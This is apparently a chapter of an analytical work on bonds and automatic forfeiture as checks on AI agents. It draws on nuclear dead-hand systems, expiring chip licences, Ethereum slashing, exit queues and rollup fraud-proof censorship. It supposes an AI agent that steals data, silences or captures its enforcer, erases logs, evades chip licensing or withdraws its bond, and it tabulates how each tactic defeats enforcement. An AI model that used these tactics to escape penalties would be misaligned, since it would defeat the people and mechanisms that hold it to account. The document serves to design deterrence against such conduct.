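Paying the bond to the victim firm compensates it, but also rewards it for deliberately staying silent. This option also fails if the agent has taken control of the firm's account, because the agent would then collect its own bond. Paying a neutral party, such as a charity, removes the firm's motive to stay silent unless the two have a private arrangement. However, it gives the charity, or somebody inside it, a reason to want the firm offline.

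If the contract destroys the bond when the firm stops signalling, the firm can't profit from silence. It can still use the threat of silence to pressure the owner, because it loses nothing by carrying out the threat. The threat would be less believable if the firm also posted a deposit that the contract destroyed along with the bond. But the firm could then lose its deposit in an honest outage, so it will probably ask for a longer deadline.

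Where the bond goes can depend on what triggers the forfeiture, so the pseudocode has a separate destination for each trigger. The contract pays the bond to the victim if somebody proves a breach, and destroys it if the signals merely stop. A firm that the agent has put out of business gets no compensation when the bond is destroyed and would need insurance, but deterrence requires only that the agent lose the money.

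### Nuclear command as a test

Governments with nuclear weapons have long had to decide what should happen if an attack kills everyone entitled to give orders. They have also had to make their threats credible, because a government that has threatened nuclear war may prefer surrender to carrying out a suicidal threat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces one solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a credible threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". A state can tie its hands by making it impossible, or very damaging, to back down. The firm isn't hurt by collecting a bond, so its will to collect is rarely in doubt. The nuclear cases are useful here as a test of whether designers trust silence as a trigger when a false alarm would be terrible.

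Kahn (2014), in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a reprinted excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, imagined an extreme form of automatic punishment, a device costing perhaps $10 billion that could kill everyone on Earth. It would be buried out of an enemy's reach and connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors, so that five nuclear explosions over the United States would set it off. Apart from the risk of coding errors, it seemed the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. Kahn rejected it because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought most decision-makers would rather live with a large risk of surprise attack.

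The Hudson Institute lists the six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. A default to forfeiture is inexorable and fairly cheap, but it does badly on avoiding accidents and on control, the two criteria that Kahn's machine failed.

Britain leaves the decision to people. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine that carries the country's nuclear missiles. A crew opens its letter only if it concludes that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* says the crew listens by several methods for naval and defence ministry transmissions, and also for new episodes of a BBC radio programme. The wait is rumoured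 to be a few days.

According to Forces News, the letters may instruct submarine captains to retaliate, not retaliate, use their own judgement, or join American or Australian command. The government has not officially confirmed these options. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (20 Working Days, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it held no documents on the options and referred the question to the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters.

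In the British system, silence transfers authority but does not determine the penalty, and an attacker cannot know the orders in the letter. This uncertainty can still deter. An agent might think a trustee's sealed instructions are equally likely to forfeit or release a $10 million bond. It would then expect to lose $5 million by silencing the firm, which is more than its $4 million gain.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

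The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on a book by the journalist David Hoffman. Beudot gives three conditions for its use: the leadership had given permission in advance, contact with the leadership had failed, and readings of light, radioactivity, pressure and ground movement suggested a nuclear attack. Three duty officers in a deep bunker would then decide whether to launch command rockets, which would broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. In Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, the system checks for signs of attack first, and stays dormant if its links to the General Staff still work.

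Former officials disagreed about whether those officers were necessary. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), records a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He described a system already in place that would launch every remaining missile after the leaders were dead, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he said it was switched on only in a crisis. The American analyst Bruce Blair also described sensors that would activate the rockets automatically. Other specialists cited in The Independent thought this unlikely but possible.

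Nine months after Korobushin's interview, Viktor Surikov contradicted him, telling Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov said it "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Danilevich also remembered the military halting development because automatic systems were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said that the trigger was deployed, but only for use in crises.

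Part of the conflict may come from two mechanisms sharing a name. According to Rijmenants (2010), Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command rockets. Witnesses who agreed that the rockets existed could then have been describing different ways of launching them. That doesn't explain Korobushin's remark about the button, and all of this testimony is from memory, some of it preserved only in an interviewer's notes. Still, the version with officers in the bunker seems more likely, because the designer of the automatic trigger had little reason to deny his own success.

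Even those officers might not have fired. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would push the button, but Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, thought the crew might see no point in firing once half the globe had been destroyed. Keeping a person in the chain guards against false firing but lowers s.

Every version required more than silence to trigger. A bond could do the same by requiring independent evidence of an attack, such as reports from several outside monitors, before a missed deadline triggers forfeiture. Fewer innocent owners would lose their bonds, but a defector could then also disarm the switch by suppressing the evidence. If the evidence survives nine attacks in ten, s is 0.9.

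Perimeter's off switch is less suited to a bond. Soviet leaders could hope that a period of tension would warn them to turn the system on. A defecting agent gives no such warning and would act while the switch was off, so a bond's switch has to be on from the day of the deposit.

Secrecy was another weakness. In an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman argued that Perimeter could deter the Americans only if the Soviets told them about it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recalls that the film *Dr. Strangelove* had made the same point about its fictional doomsday machine. But Perimeter may have had a second purpose. Two of its former insiders, in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said that it restrained Soviet leaders from launching too soon. If a radar signal was ambiguous, they could turn Perimeter on and wait, confident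 of retaliation if the attack was real. Similarly, a firm with a reliable switch can investigate a suspected leak without rushing to seize the bond before an attacker stops the firm from acting.

A working switch also cannot preserve the penalty. Russian Defense Policy quotes a general, Yesin, saying that Perimeter still functions and has even improved, but that by the time it operates, Russia could launch only what survived the first strike. Similarly, a bond loses its value as a penalty if the defector can crash the price of the asset it is held in.

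### Do states tie their hands at all?

Reiter disputes that governments follow Schelling's advice to bind themselves. He argues that they value the freedom to stay out of the wrong war more than the added credibility, and he denies that Perimeter gave a computer the power to start a war. He says that states bind themselves only narrowly when they do it at all. They are more likely to spend money on a commitment beforehand, which shows resolve but leaves them free to choose later.

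His claim is about what states do, and he accepts that some ways of tying hands would work if anyone used them. He says this is partly why states avoid them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested the credibility of automated nuclear threats in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that might help Estonia. All three studies found some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than threats under human control, though the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation was more likely to cause accidental nuclear use.

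Reiter limits his argument to war and expects people to be more willing to bind themselves where flexibility matters less. A mistaken forfeiture costs money, which an insurer or a court can sometimes restore, so bond designers can accept the automatic execution that generals refused. Reluctance should return as the sums grow, since an owner who would risk $10,000 on a switch with a one percent chance of misfiring may well refuse to risk all its capital.

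### Chips whose licence lapses

Some proposals for governing AI hardware apply the same default to computing power. In the design usually called offline licensing, each AI chip contains a public key and a protected counter. A regulator or the manufacturer issues signed licences, each valid for one chip and a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, runs until the counter reaches the limit, and then stops or slows down unless its owner has loaded a new licence. Because the chip counts computation, it doesn't need an outside clock, which the owner could set back.

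The owner forfeits the use of the chip, so the threat works even against a defector with no money. An AI agent that ran on licensed chips and disabled the licensing authority would eventually shut down as its licences ran out. Until then it could try to steal the authority's signing key, gather unused licences or move to chips without the lock. Lawful users would want licences long enough to outlast any failure at the authority, but a licence that covers 90 days of normal use would also give the agent 90 days to try these things.

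Intel has sold server processors with built-in functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. Nvidia's software for sharing a graphics processor among virtual machines borrows licences for a limited time and reduces performance if it cannot renew them. Full performance therefore lapses by default, but software enforces the limit, and an agent in control of the machine might alter that software. No AI chip on general sale is publicly known to enforce an expiring licence in its own circuits. In 2025, Nvidia opposed building kill switches into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could use them too.

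## Automatic slashing and penalties for inactivity

Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts, slashes validators that sign conflicting messages, meaning it takes some of their stake. In an emergency, its inactivity leak also drains the stake of validators that stop voting. Every node, a computer that keeps and checks a copy of the blockchain, applies the same rules, so the penalties need no bank or trustee, and a defector gains nothing by disabling one node.

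### From two signatures to a forced exit

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch of 6.4 minutes. One validator may propose a block in each slot, and every validator votes once per epoch. A vote links two checkpoints, a source and a target, which are blocks at the start of an epoch. The source is the latest checkpoint that, as far as the validator knows, two-thirds of the stake has backed. The target is the checkpoint the validator wants the network to back next. A checkpoint becomes final after two successful rounds of voting.

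Two chapters of Benjamin Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, eth2book's *Casper FFG* and eth2book's *Slashing*, describe the offences:

- In a double vote, a validator signs two different votes for the same target epoch.
- In a surround vote, one of a validator's votes spans another. Suppose it votes from checkpoint 10 to 11 and later from 9 to 12. The later vote presents 9 as the latest checkpoint with two-thirds backing, although the validator has already vouched for 10.
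- In a double proposal, a validator signs two different blocks for the same slot.

The voting rules make it expensive to finalise two conflicting histories. Each history needs votes from two-thirds of the stake, and two groups of that size overlap by at least one-third of the stake. The validators in the overlap must have cast a double vote or a surround vote, and their signatures identify them.

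Because validators sign every vote and block, anyone who holds two conflicting messages from the same validator can prove the offence without witnesses. A program verifies the proof by checking both signatures and comparing the contents. It doesn't have to decide which message is right or why the validator signed both.

Finding the two messages can be harder, since detecting a surround vote may require searching a long history of votes. Most nodes leave the search to specialised detectors, which pass the evidence to the validators that propose blocks. Once a proposer includes the evidence in a block, every node that processes the block marks the offender as slashed, deducts an initial penalty and starts the offender's forced exit. The rest of the stake stays locked for at least 36 days.

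Each block can now include only one report of conflicting votes, but a single report can cover many validators that voted in the same slot. If a third of all validators cast conflicting votes in one epoch, 32 reports could, in the best case, slash them all in about six and a half minutes.

Of the five functions of enforcement, anyone can perform detection, and every node repeats judging and execution. One reliable detector and one willing proposer are enough to start the process. To escape the penalty, a defector has to keep the evidence out of every block until its stake has left the network. A small validator cannot do that, though a group with enough stake to control block production might.

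Nobody pays the detectors, however. The proposer that includes the evidence receives 1/4096 of the offender's balance, or about 0.008 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for an offender with 32 ETH. The software provides for a separate whistleblower's share, but the proposer currently collects that too, because it could copy somebody else's report. Edgington thinks there are enough volunteers for now. Rated Network's *Slashings* also suggests that no single company dominates reporting. By June 2026, 573 validators had been slashed, and Coinbase, the most frequent reporter, had reported 57 slashings.

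### The size of the penalty

Edgington's guide gives an initial penalty of 1/32 of the validator's balance, or 1 ETH for the standard 32 ETH. That was the rule until May 2025, when an upgrade that included EIP-7251 raised the maximum balance that counts for one validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH. The initial penalty is proportional to the balance, as *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* explains, so at the old rate of 1/32 the largest validators would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake. The upgrade's specification, Ethereum's *Electra*, sets the initial penalty at 1/4096 of the balance, which is 0.008 ETH on 32 ETH and 0.5 ETH on 2,048 ETH.

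This is the same fraction as the proposer's reward. An operator that reports one of its own validators, in a block proposed by another of them, therefore recovers the whole initial penalty. The serious deterrent comes 18 days after the slashing, when the network deducts a correlation penalty:

min(B, 3SB/T)

Here B is the validator's balance, S is the stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after its own slashing, and T is the total stake. The penalty reaches the validator's whole balance when one-third of all stake has offended. For a validator with 32 ETH it works out as follows:

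| Stake slashed within the 36 days | Correlation penalty before May 2025 | Correlation penalty now |
|---|---|---|
| One validator in 1.2 million | 0 | 0.00008 ETH |
| 1% | 0 | 0.96 ETH |
| 5% | 4 ETH | 4.8 ETH |
| One-third | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The old calculation rounded down to whole ETH, so a validator slashed along with 1 percent of the stake paid no correlation penalty. The new one calculates the penalty in billionths of an ETH per ETH of balance, so penalties for small slashings no longer round to zero.

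A slashed validator also pays the penalty for missed votes throughout the 36 days, even if it keeps voting. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts this at about 0.05 ETH. A lone offender with 32 ETH therefore loses roughly 0.06 ETH, or 0.2 percent of its stake. It also loses its place as a validator and the rewards it would have earned.

In the deterrence condition, the size of the bond at risk depends on how many other validators offend at about the same time. An attempt to finalise two histories requires a third of the validators to act together, and they would lose their entire bonds. The automatic penalty would do little to deter a single validator that can make $1,000 by contradicting itself once. Using slashing to hold a single agent to its word would require a different formula, because the agent's gain doesn't depend on how many others cheat.

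The network destroys the stake it takes, except for a small reward paid to the proposer. Victims therefore receive no compensation, which also means they cannot profit from a false accusation.

### Slashings in practice

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators in one cluster. They used SSV Network, a system that splits each validator's key among several operators so that none can sign alone. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) dates the slashing to 13:17 UTC. SSV staff contacted Ankr, the staking company that owned the validators, at 13:38, and Ankr had shut down the affected operators by 13:45. Ankr later confirmed that during maintenance it had mistakenly run a second copy of the validators outside SSV. The two copies signed conflicting votes.

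SSV Network had a reputational interest in blaming a customer, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error and rules out a software fault. Another validator, outside the Ankr cluster, lost stake about an hour and a half earlier. cryptonewz's *Ethereum Rare Mass Slashing Event Linked to Operator Issues* (2025) reports that its operators had moved it from another provider two months before, and that investigators suspected a leftover second setup was the cause.

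The published figures for the losses are inconsistent. According to cryptonewz, one validator with a stake of 2,020 ETH lost about 0.3 ETH, or $1,300. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* multiplied that loss by 40 to get a total of more than $52,000. But the initial penalty should be 0.49 ETH on a stake of 2,020 ETH, and only 0.008 ETH on 32 ETH. If all 40 validators had staked 32 ETH each, their initial penalties would total 0.31 ETH, which may be the source of the reported 0.3 ETH. Penalties for missed votes would add about 2 ETH and the correlation penalty about 0.13 ETH. On that assumption, the group lost about $10,000 out of a combined stake worth about $5.5 million.

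The older rule was harsher. CryptoSlate reports that nearly 100 validators tied to the company Bitcoin Suisse lost almost $200,000 in November 2023. That is about $2,000 each, or roughly 1 ETH at the time, which is consistent with the old initial penalty.

Accidents like Ankr's account for nearly all slashings. Edgington attributes every case he knows of to an operator running the same keys on two machines, except for one in which a validator attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks to proposers. Operators often run the second machine to avoid penalties for being offline, but it can cause the validator to sign conflicting messages, so the usual advice is to accept some downtime instead.

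This record is good evidence that slashing executes when nobody resists it. The Ankr penalty took effect before anyone had reviewed the case, and Ankr had no one to appeal to. But a careless operator doesn't try to silence the detectors or bribe the proposers, so the slashings to date provide little evidence about s, the chance that forfeiture survives an attack.

### The inactivity leak

Slashing can't punish a validator for being offline, because an offline validator signs no messages to compare. Finality needs the votes of two-thirds of the stake, so if more than a third goes offline, the network continues to produce blocks but can't finalise them. A smart contract could still forfeit a bond in that state, but the transfer would remain reversible.

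The leak begins once the network has gone more than four epochs without finality. From then on it charges silent validators a penalty that grows with every epoch, until those still voting hold two-thirds of what remains. eth2book's *Inactivity leak* approximates the balance of a validator that is offline throughout as

B(t) = B₀ · exp(−t²/2α)

where B₀ is its starting balance, t is the number of epochs since the last finality and α is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. After one day the validator has lost only 0.15 percent. After 4,096 epochs, or 18 days, it has lost 39 percent.

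Suppose 40 percent of the stake goes silent. The remaining 60 percent must come to represent two-thirds of the total, so the total has to shrink to 90 percent of its original size. The silent stake therefore has to fall from 40 to 30, which is three-quarters of what it was. Setting exp(−t²/2α) to 0.75 gives

t = √(2α · ln(4/3)) ≈ 3,100 epochs

or about 14 days. By then a silent validator that began with 32 ETH has 24.

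Short interruptions draw much smaller penalties. The network keeps an inactivity score for each validator and sets the penalty in proportion to it. During a leak, the score rises by 4 for each missed vote and falls by 1 for each correct and timely one, so a validator that votes at least 80 percent of the time stays near zero. If a validator votes 70 percent of the time, its score rises one-eighth as fast as that of a validator that is always offline.

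The network also ejects a validator whose balance has fallen by about half, which takes almost three weeks for one that started with 32 ETH. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* found in simulations that the ejection threshold hardly affects the recovery of finality unless it is impractically high, because finality returns mostly through the shrinking of inactive validators' stakes.

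Ethereum's main network first entered an inactivity leak on 12 May 2023, when it went nine epochs, or just under an hour, without normal finality. Penalties over such a short period are negligible. The leak has never run there for the weeks it would need to restore finality after a large loss of validators.

The inactivity leak lets the enforcer of a forfeiture mechanism recover from an attack. On Ethereum, the enforcer is the validators, who jointly decide which transactions become final, including those that collect bonds. If an attack permanently destroys 40 percent of them, the leak lets the rest finalize transactions again in two weeks without anyone's permission. They can then still finalize the collection of a defector's bond, provided that the defector cannot withdraw it in the meantime.

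However, the leak penalizes silent validators regardless of why they are silent. Edgington describes an attacker that knocks other validators offline, or keeps their votes out of blocks, while continuing to vote itself. The victims lose stake as if they had abandoned their duties. To make this attack more expensive, the network pays no rewards for voting during a leak, so the attacker forgoes two weeks of those rewards in the example.

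The attacker may think the price worth paying. If it holds 30 percent of the stake and silences another 40 percent, its share will have risen to 30/90, or one-third, when finality returns after 14 days, even though it has bought no stake. The silenced validators' scores take time to fall, so even if they reconnect immediately, each loses about another 1.6 ETH over the next three days. This raises the attacker's share to about 34 percent, more than it needs to block finality by itself.

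A network failure can produce a similar result without an attacker. If a long break in communications splits the validators in half, each half's copy of the blockchain records the other half as inactive and drains the other half's stake. After about three weeks, both halves finalise their copies and the split is permanent. Edgington calls this an accepted outcome for any fault that nobody can repair within a few weeks. A bond in a smart contract would then exist on both copies, and its owner might forfeit it on one and recover it on the other.

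### What a program can judge

Most of the promises that people want agents to keep are unlike the rule against voting twice.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Cast one vote per epoch | Two signed votes | A program |
| Offer all clients the same price | Two signed quotes for the same minute | A program |
| Treat all transactions alike | A statistical pattern | A program, with some false convictions |
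| Do good work | The work and a standard to compare it with | A person or an appointed evaluator |
| Keep data secret | Leaked copies, access logs, witnesses | An investigator or a court |

A designer can sometimes make a breach provable, as the price promise shows. If the agent has to sign every quote with the key registered for its bond, two clients who compare their quotes can prove that it broke the promise. The contract would have to make unsigned quotes worthless, or the agent would stop signing.

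The trading firm's secrecy agreement is hard to enforce this way. The agent can sell order data without signing anything in its registered name, and a buyer of stolen data is unlikely to require a signature. A copy of the data on somebody else's server proves that it leaked but not who leaked it. The firm can automate the forfeiture of its $10 million bond, but a judge still has to order it, and the agent can attack the judge.

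*Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a design for a blockchain that records signed claims, proposes extending slashing beyond self-contradiction to three new validator offences. Including a claim with an invalid signature is the easiest to prove, because any honest validator can check the signature. Proving that a validator favoured some kinds of claims over others requires a statistical test that controls for the fees people paid. Proving that a validator inflated its own reputation through friendly claimants requires rules of thumb about which addresses seem to deal with each other.

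The design leaves the last two tests to an appendix that has not yet been written. Its penalties rise from the invalid signature to the inflated reputation, on the grounds that the later offences are harder to detect and do more damage. An offence that is harder to detect does call for a larger penalty if offenders weigh only the expected loss. But here the largest penalty also rests on the weakest proof, so innocent validators with unusual customers have the most to lose from an error. A dishonest rival could also create the suspicious pattern on purpose by sending claims to the validator it wants to ruin.

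### Bonds for AI agents

Two draft standards for Ethereum already cover parts of a market for AI agents. Gatta and colleagues describe one of them, ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, as a set of three registries. The first gives each agent an identifying token and records the address that controls the agent. The second stores feedback from clients but doesn't prescribe how to combine the ratings into a score. The third, the validation registry, stores evidence such as cryptographic proofs or reports from hardware that can confirm which software it is running.

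ERC-8004 does not define what counts as a breach or collect a stake, so it has no penalty whose execution could be assessed. A marketplace could use its records as evidence, but would have to supply the judge and the bond. The token identifies an agent only within the system, and a dishonest owner may be able to abandon it and register another.

Under ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, a client deposits the payment for a job in a smart contract, an agent submits the work, and an evaluator accepts or rejects it. The contract pays the agent if the evaluator accepts the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it.

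The money at risk here belongs to the client, so it is a payment held in escrow, not a bond. An agent that submits bad work loses its fee but none of its own assets. That may be enough to deter lazy work, but it wouldn't deter an agent that could use the job to steal data worth $4 million.

The contract carries out whatever the evaluator decides, but it doesn't protect the decision itself. An agent that captures the evaluator can approve its own work. If someone silences the evaluator, the result depends on the default. A default refund gives the client free work, and a default payment rewards an agent that may have done nothing. The standard thus relies on an evaluator who is honest and able to respond, as a standby letter of credit relies on a beneficiary who is able to make a demand.

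*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* replaces the evaluator with a program. Every contract specifies a reward, a penalty and a verification function, which examines the agent's output and returns pass or fail. The design allows only tasks that such a function can check, which excludes open-ended research and creative work. An agent remains liable for its subcontractors' violations, so it cannot avoid the penalty by delegating the task.

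The design also limits how much liability an agent can take on, which prevents a fragile agent from accepting obligations it cannot meet. Auditors test whether the agent follows constraints, resists invented facts and responds properly to ethical pressure. The agent's worst result caps the combined penalties of all its open contracts, and the cap falls as the audit ages.

However, a ceiling on what an agent can owe does not ensure deterrence, which requires that a defector lose at least a certain amount. An agent with a ceiling of $1 million has no reason to refuse a theft worth $4 million, even if the penalty is certain to execute, as the design assumes. The verification function would also miss the theft if the agent delivered perfect work to its client and sold the data through another channel.

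Gatta and colleagues come closest to a true bond for agents, but their model has no judge and in effect sets both p and s to 1.

Adding s to their comparison shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose an agent handles $10 million of customers' business and can steal half of it. The agent has a $4 million stake and would need $1 million to start again under a new name. If it always loses the stake when it cheats, cheating earns it $5 million − $4 million − $1 million = $0. Honest work earns a 2 percent fee, or $200,000, less 1 percent of the stake, or $40,000, for tying up the capital. Honesty is therefore better by $160,000, leaving aside the cost of doing the work and the value of the agent's future reputation.

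If the agent can reduce s to 0.2 at no cost, its expected loss of stake falls from $4 million to $800,000. Cheating then earns $3.2 million (5 − 0.8 − 1), twenty times as much as honesty.

Demanding a larger stake still helps at that level, because each extra dollar costs a cheat an expected 20 cents and an honest agent one cent. If s falls below 0.01, a larger stake makes cheating more attractive, because a cheat almost never loses the stake and so expects to lose less than an honest agent pays for the capital every period.

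## Unbonding periods and challenge windows

A slashing rule can take only stake that has not been withdrawn. If an agent sells the trading firm's data on Monday and withdraws its bond on Tuesday, nothing can be recovered on Wednesday, even with perfect proof of the sale. Many blockchains therefore impose an unbonding period, a wait between asking to withdraw a stake and receiving it. A challenge window similarly delays a claim from taking effect until others have had time to dispute it.

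### The timing requirement

Forfeiture can succeed only if

time locked after the breach > detection + proof + recording + execution

Recording means delivering the proof to whoever orders the forfeiture. On a blockchain, this means getting it into a block. The designer has to estimate all four durations assuming an attack, because a defector can lengthen each one.

| Term | How a defector can lengthen it |
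|---|---|
| Detection | Erase logs, sell the data in small batches, or ask the buyer to wait before using it |
| Proof | Destroy evidence, dispute every document, appeal |
| Recording | Cut the enforcer's connection, fill the blocks, or bribe the validators that propose them |
| Execution | Open further disputes that must end before the bond can move |

Suppose the time the firm takes to notice a leak is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 days, and the other three steps then take 12 days. If the bond stays locked for 60 days after the sale, the firm has 48 days to notice the leak and a 91 percent chance of doing so. An agent that erases the access logs might raise the mean to 80 days, which cuts that chance to 45 percent. The agent would still expect to forfeit $4.5 million of its $10 million bond, more than the $4 million it gains.

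If the agent also extends the 12 days to 30, the firm has only 30 days to notice. The probability drops to 31 percent, and defection is profitable unless the two attacks together cost more than about $870,000. Locking the bond for another 11 days would restore deterrence.

The unbonding period protects the firm only if it starts after the agent's last opportunity to break the agreement. An agent that can keep working after giving notice will give notice, sell the data on the last day of the period and collect its bond the next morning. The contract should therefore cut off the agent's access to the data when the period begins.

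A designer can also let a claim keep the bond locked until somebody decides the case. The firm then only has to detect the leak and file before the bond would otherwise unlock. But a rival could use the same rule to lock up an honest agent's money, so the contract should require claimants to post a deposit, which they forfeit if the claim fails.

### Rewriting history after withdrawing

Unbonding periods also protect the blockchain's own record. In a long-range attack, former validators use their old signing keys to build a false history that begins before they left:

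1. A group of validators holds two-thirds of the stake in March.
2. The group withdraws everything in April but keeps its keys.
3. In June it returns to a block from March and signs a different successor, then builds further blocks on top.

The signatures are genuine, and the group did hold two-thirds of the stake at the time. Anyone can prove that its members signed two conflicting histories, but those members have no stake left to lose. Someone else could also buy their old keys and carry out the attack, since a former validator has little reason not to sell a key that no longer controls any money.

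Nodes that stayed online are safe, because they refuse to reverse blocks they have already accepted as final. The attack works against new nodes and nodes that have been offline for a long time. A defector could show such a node a history in which the defector's own bond was never forfeited.

The usual defence is to start each new or returning node from a recent checkpoint, obtained from a source its owner trusts. The checkpoint must be recent enough that validators who sign a conflicting history would still have plenty of stake to lose. Ethereum calls the longest safe age the weak subjectivity period. D'Amato and Elowsson (2025), in *EIP-8061*, a proposal to speed up withdrawals, give its length in epochs as

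256 + (0.1 × total stake) / (4/3 × exits + 2/3 × entries + 2 × mergers)

Exits, entries and mergers are the most stake that can leave, join or move between validators in one epoch. The factor of 0.1 is the loss of safety the designers accept. Finalising two conflicting histories normally exposes at least a third of the stake to slashing. With a checkpoint at the age limit, at least about 23 percent is still exposed.

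With 36 million ETH staked and the limits then in force, the formula gives about 3,530 epochs, or 15.7 days. The proposal would raise the limit on exits from 256 to about 1,098 ETH per epoch and nearly double the limit on mergers, shortening the period to about 7 days. Stakers would get their money sooner, and returning nodes would need a fresher checkpoint. Ethereum's *Gloas -- Weak Subjectivity Guide* already includes the change in the specification for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam.

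### Exit queues and current waits

Ethereum limits how much stake can leave in each epoch, and the rest queues. Without the limit, a third of the validators could help finalise one history, leave together, and then help finalise another with nothing at stake. At 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day, a third of the 36 million ETH staked would need about seven months to leave. Under the proposal, which also lets departing validators use spare capacity set aside for mergers, it could leave in about four weeks.

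| System | Fixed wait | Further wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 27 hours after a validator stops work | The exit queue, from about a day to several weeks |
| Cosmos Hub | 21 days | None |
| EigenLayer | 14 days | Ethereum's own wait, if the stake belongs to a validator |

The Cosmos Hub is a blockchain that connects other blockchains, and holders of its currency can vote to change its unbonding period. EigenLayer, a restaking system, lets users pledge assets already staked on Ethereum to other services as well. It set its 14-day wait when it introduced slashing in April 2025.

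Ethereum's exit queue varies too much for a designer to rely on it, because a defector can choose to leave when the wait is short. In September 2025 the staking company Kiln withdrew all its validators as a precaution after a theft, and Protos' *Staked ETH exit queue reaches 45 days, highest in over two years* reported 2.5 million ETH waiting to leave. By about the start of November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Ethereum Staking Metrics Signal Bullish Shift as Entry Queue Surpasses Exit Queue*, only 1,682 ETH remained and the wait was about a day.

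Ethereum validators stay active and keep earning rewards while they queue to exit, according to *Understanding the Current Ethereum Validator Exit Queue*, a guide by the staking company stake.fish, so a validator can break the rules on its last day of service. Once it exits, anyone with proof has 27 hours to get that proof into a block. Ethereum then pays departing validators in rotation. Head Topics put this wait at another 7.1 days, but it gives the enforcer no extra time because the network can no longer slash them.

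Twenty-seven hours may be enough for two conflicting votes, since a detector can find them and prove the offence within minutes. It would be far too short for the trading firm, which might not notice a leak for weeks. The firm should set its own waiting period in the contract that holds the bond.

### How a rollup dispute works

An optimistic rollup reports its results to a smart contract on Ethereum, which can't afford to repeat the work. Anyone who disputes a report usually has about seven days to do so. A dispute goes as follows:

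1. A proposer reports the rollup's new balances and puts down a deposit.
2. A challenger reruns the same transactions, gets a different result, and posts a counterclaim with its own deposit.
3. The two sides state what the computation looked like at its halfway point. If they disagree there, the error lies in the first half, and otherwise in the second. They repeat this on the faulty half until a single step remains.
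4. The contract executes that step itself and rejects the claim that got it wrong.
5. The winner recovers its deposit and the loser forfeits its own. The challenger may receive part of the forfeited money.

Narrowing a dispute over a billion-step computation to a single step takes about 30 halvings, so disputes stay short even for very large computations. Designs differ in how many pieces they split the computation into each round, and some let many challengers join the same dispute.

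Each side has a limited time for its moves and loses if that time runs out. A challenger who is right about the computation can therefore still lose if an attacker keeps the challenger's transactions off the blockchain for long enough. A successful false report could give the attacker every asset that users have moved to the rollup.

The major rollups set their challenge windows at seven days based on an assumption about the worst form of censorship, in which attackers control enough stake to decide which blocks count. Many people in the Ethereum community believe that users would agree within a week on new software that excluded the attackers. However, an attacker can also censor a challenger without controlling any stake.

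### The price of bribed censorship

An attacker can pay block proposers to leave a transaction out. In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten, Mamageishvili and Sudakov model this as a bidding game. The challenge window lasts T blocks, and a defender with budget D must get N transactions into different blocks. In each block, the defender offers the proposer a fee to include a transaction. The attacker, with budget A, sees the offer and can match it to keep the transaction out, and only the winner of each round pays.

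Their first theorem says that the attacker can guarantee victory if and only if

A ≥ D(T − N + 1)/N

To see why, suppose the defender offers D/N in every block. It can afford to win N times, so the attacker has to stop it in at least T − N + 1 blocks, at a cost of D/N each. If the attacker cannot pay the total, the defender wins. An attacker that can pay it blocks every offer of D/N or less and lets larger ones through, so the defender runs out of money before its Nth success.

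In the Arbitrum case from the first section, T is about 50,000, N is about 60 and the prize is about $10 billion. The ratio (T − N + 1)/N is about 832, so the defender needs about $12 million to be safe against an attacker willing to spend the whole $10 billion.

That figure assumes every proposer takes the best offer. About 2 percent run Ethereum's default software, which fills blocks in order of the fee paid per unit of computation. To keep the defender out of such a block, the attacker has to fill almost all of it with transactions that pay a higher rate, which costs about 60 times as much as matching the defender's offer. With 1,000 such blocks in the week, the amount the defender needs falls to about $5.6 million.

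The theorem also implies that the defender would need about $84 million in the simpler model if Arbitrum shortened its challenge window to one day (7,200 blocks) and changed nothing else.

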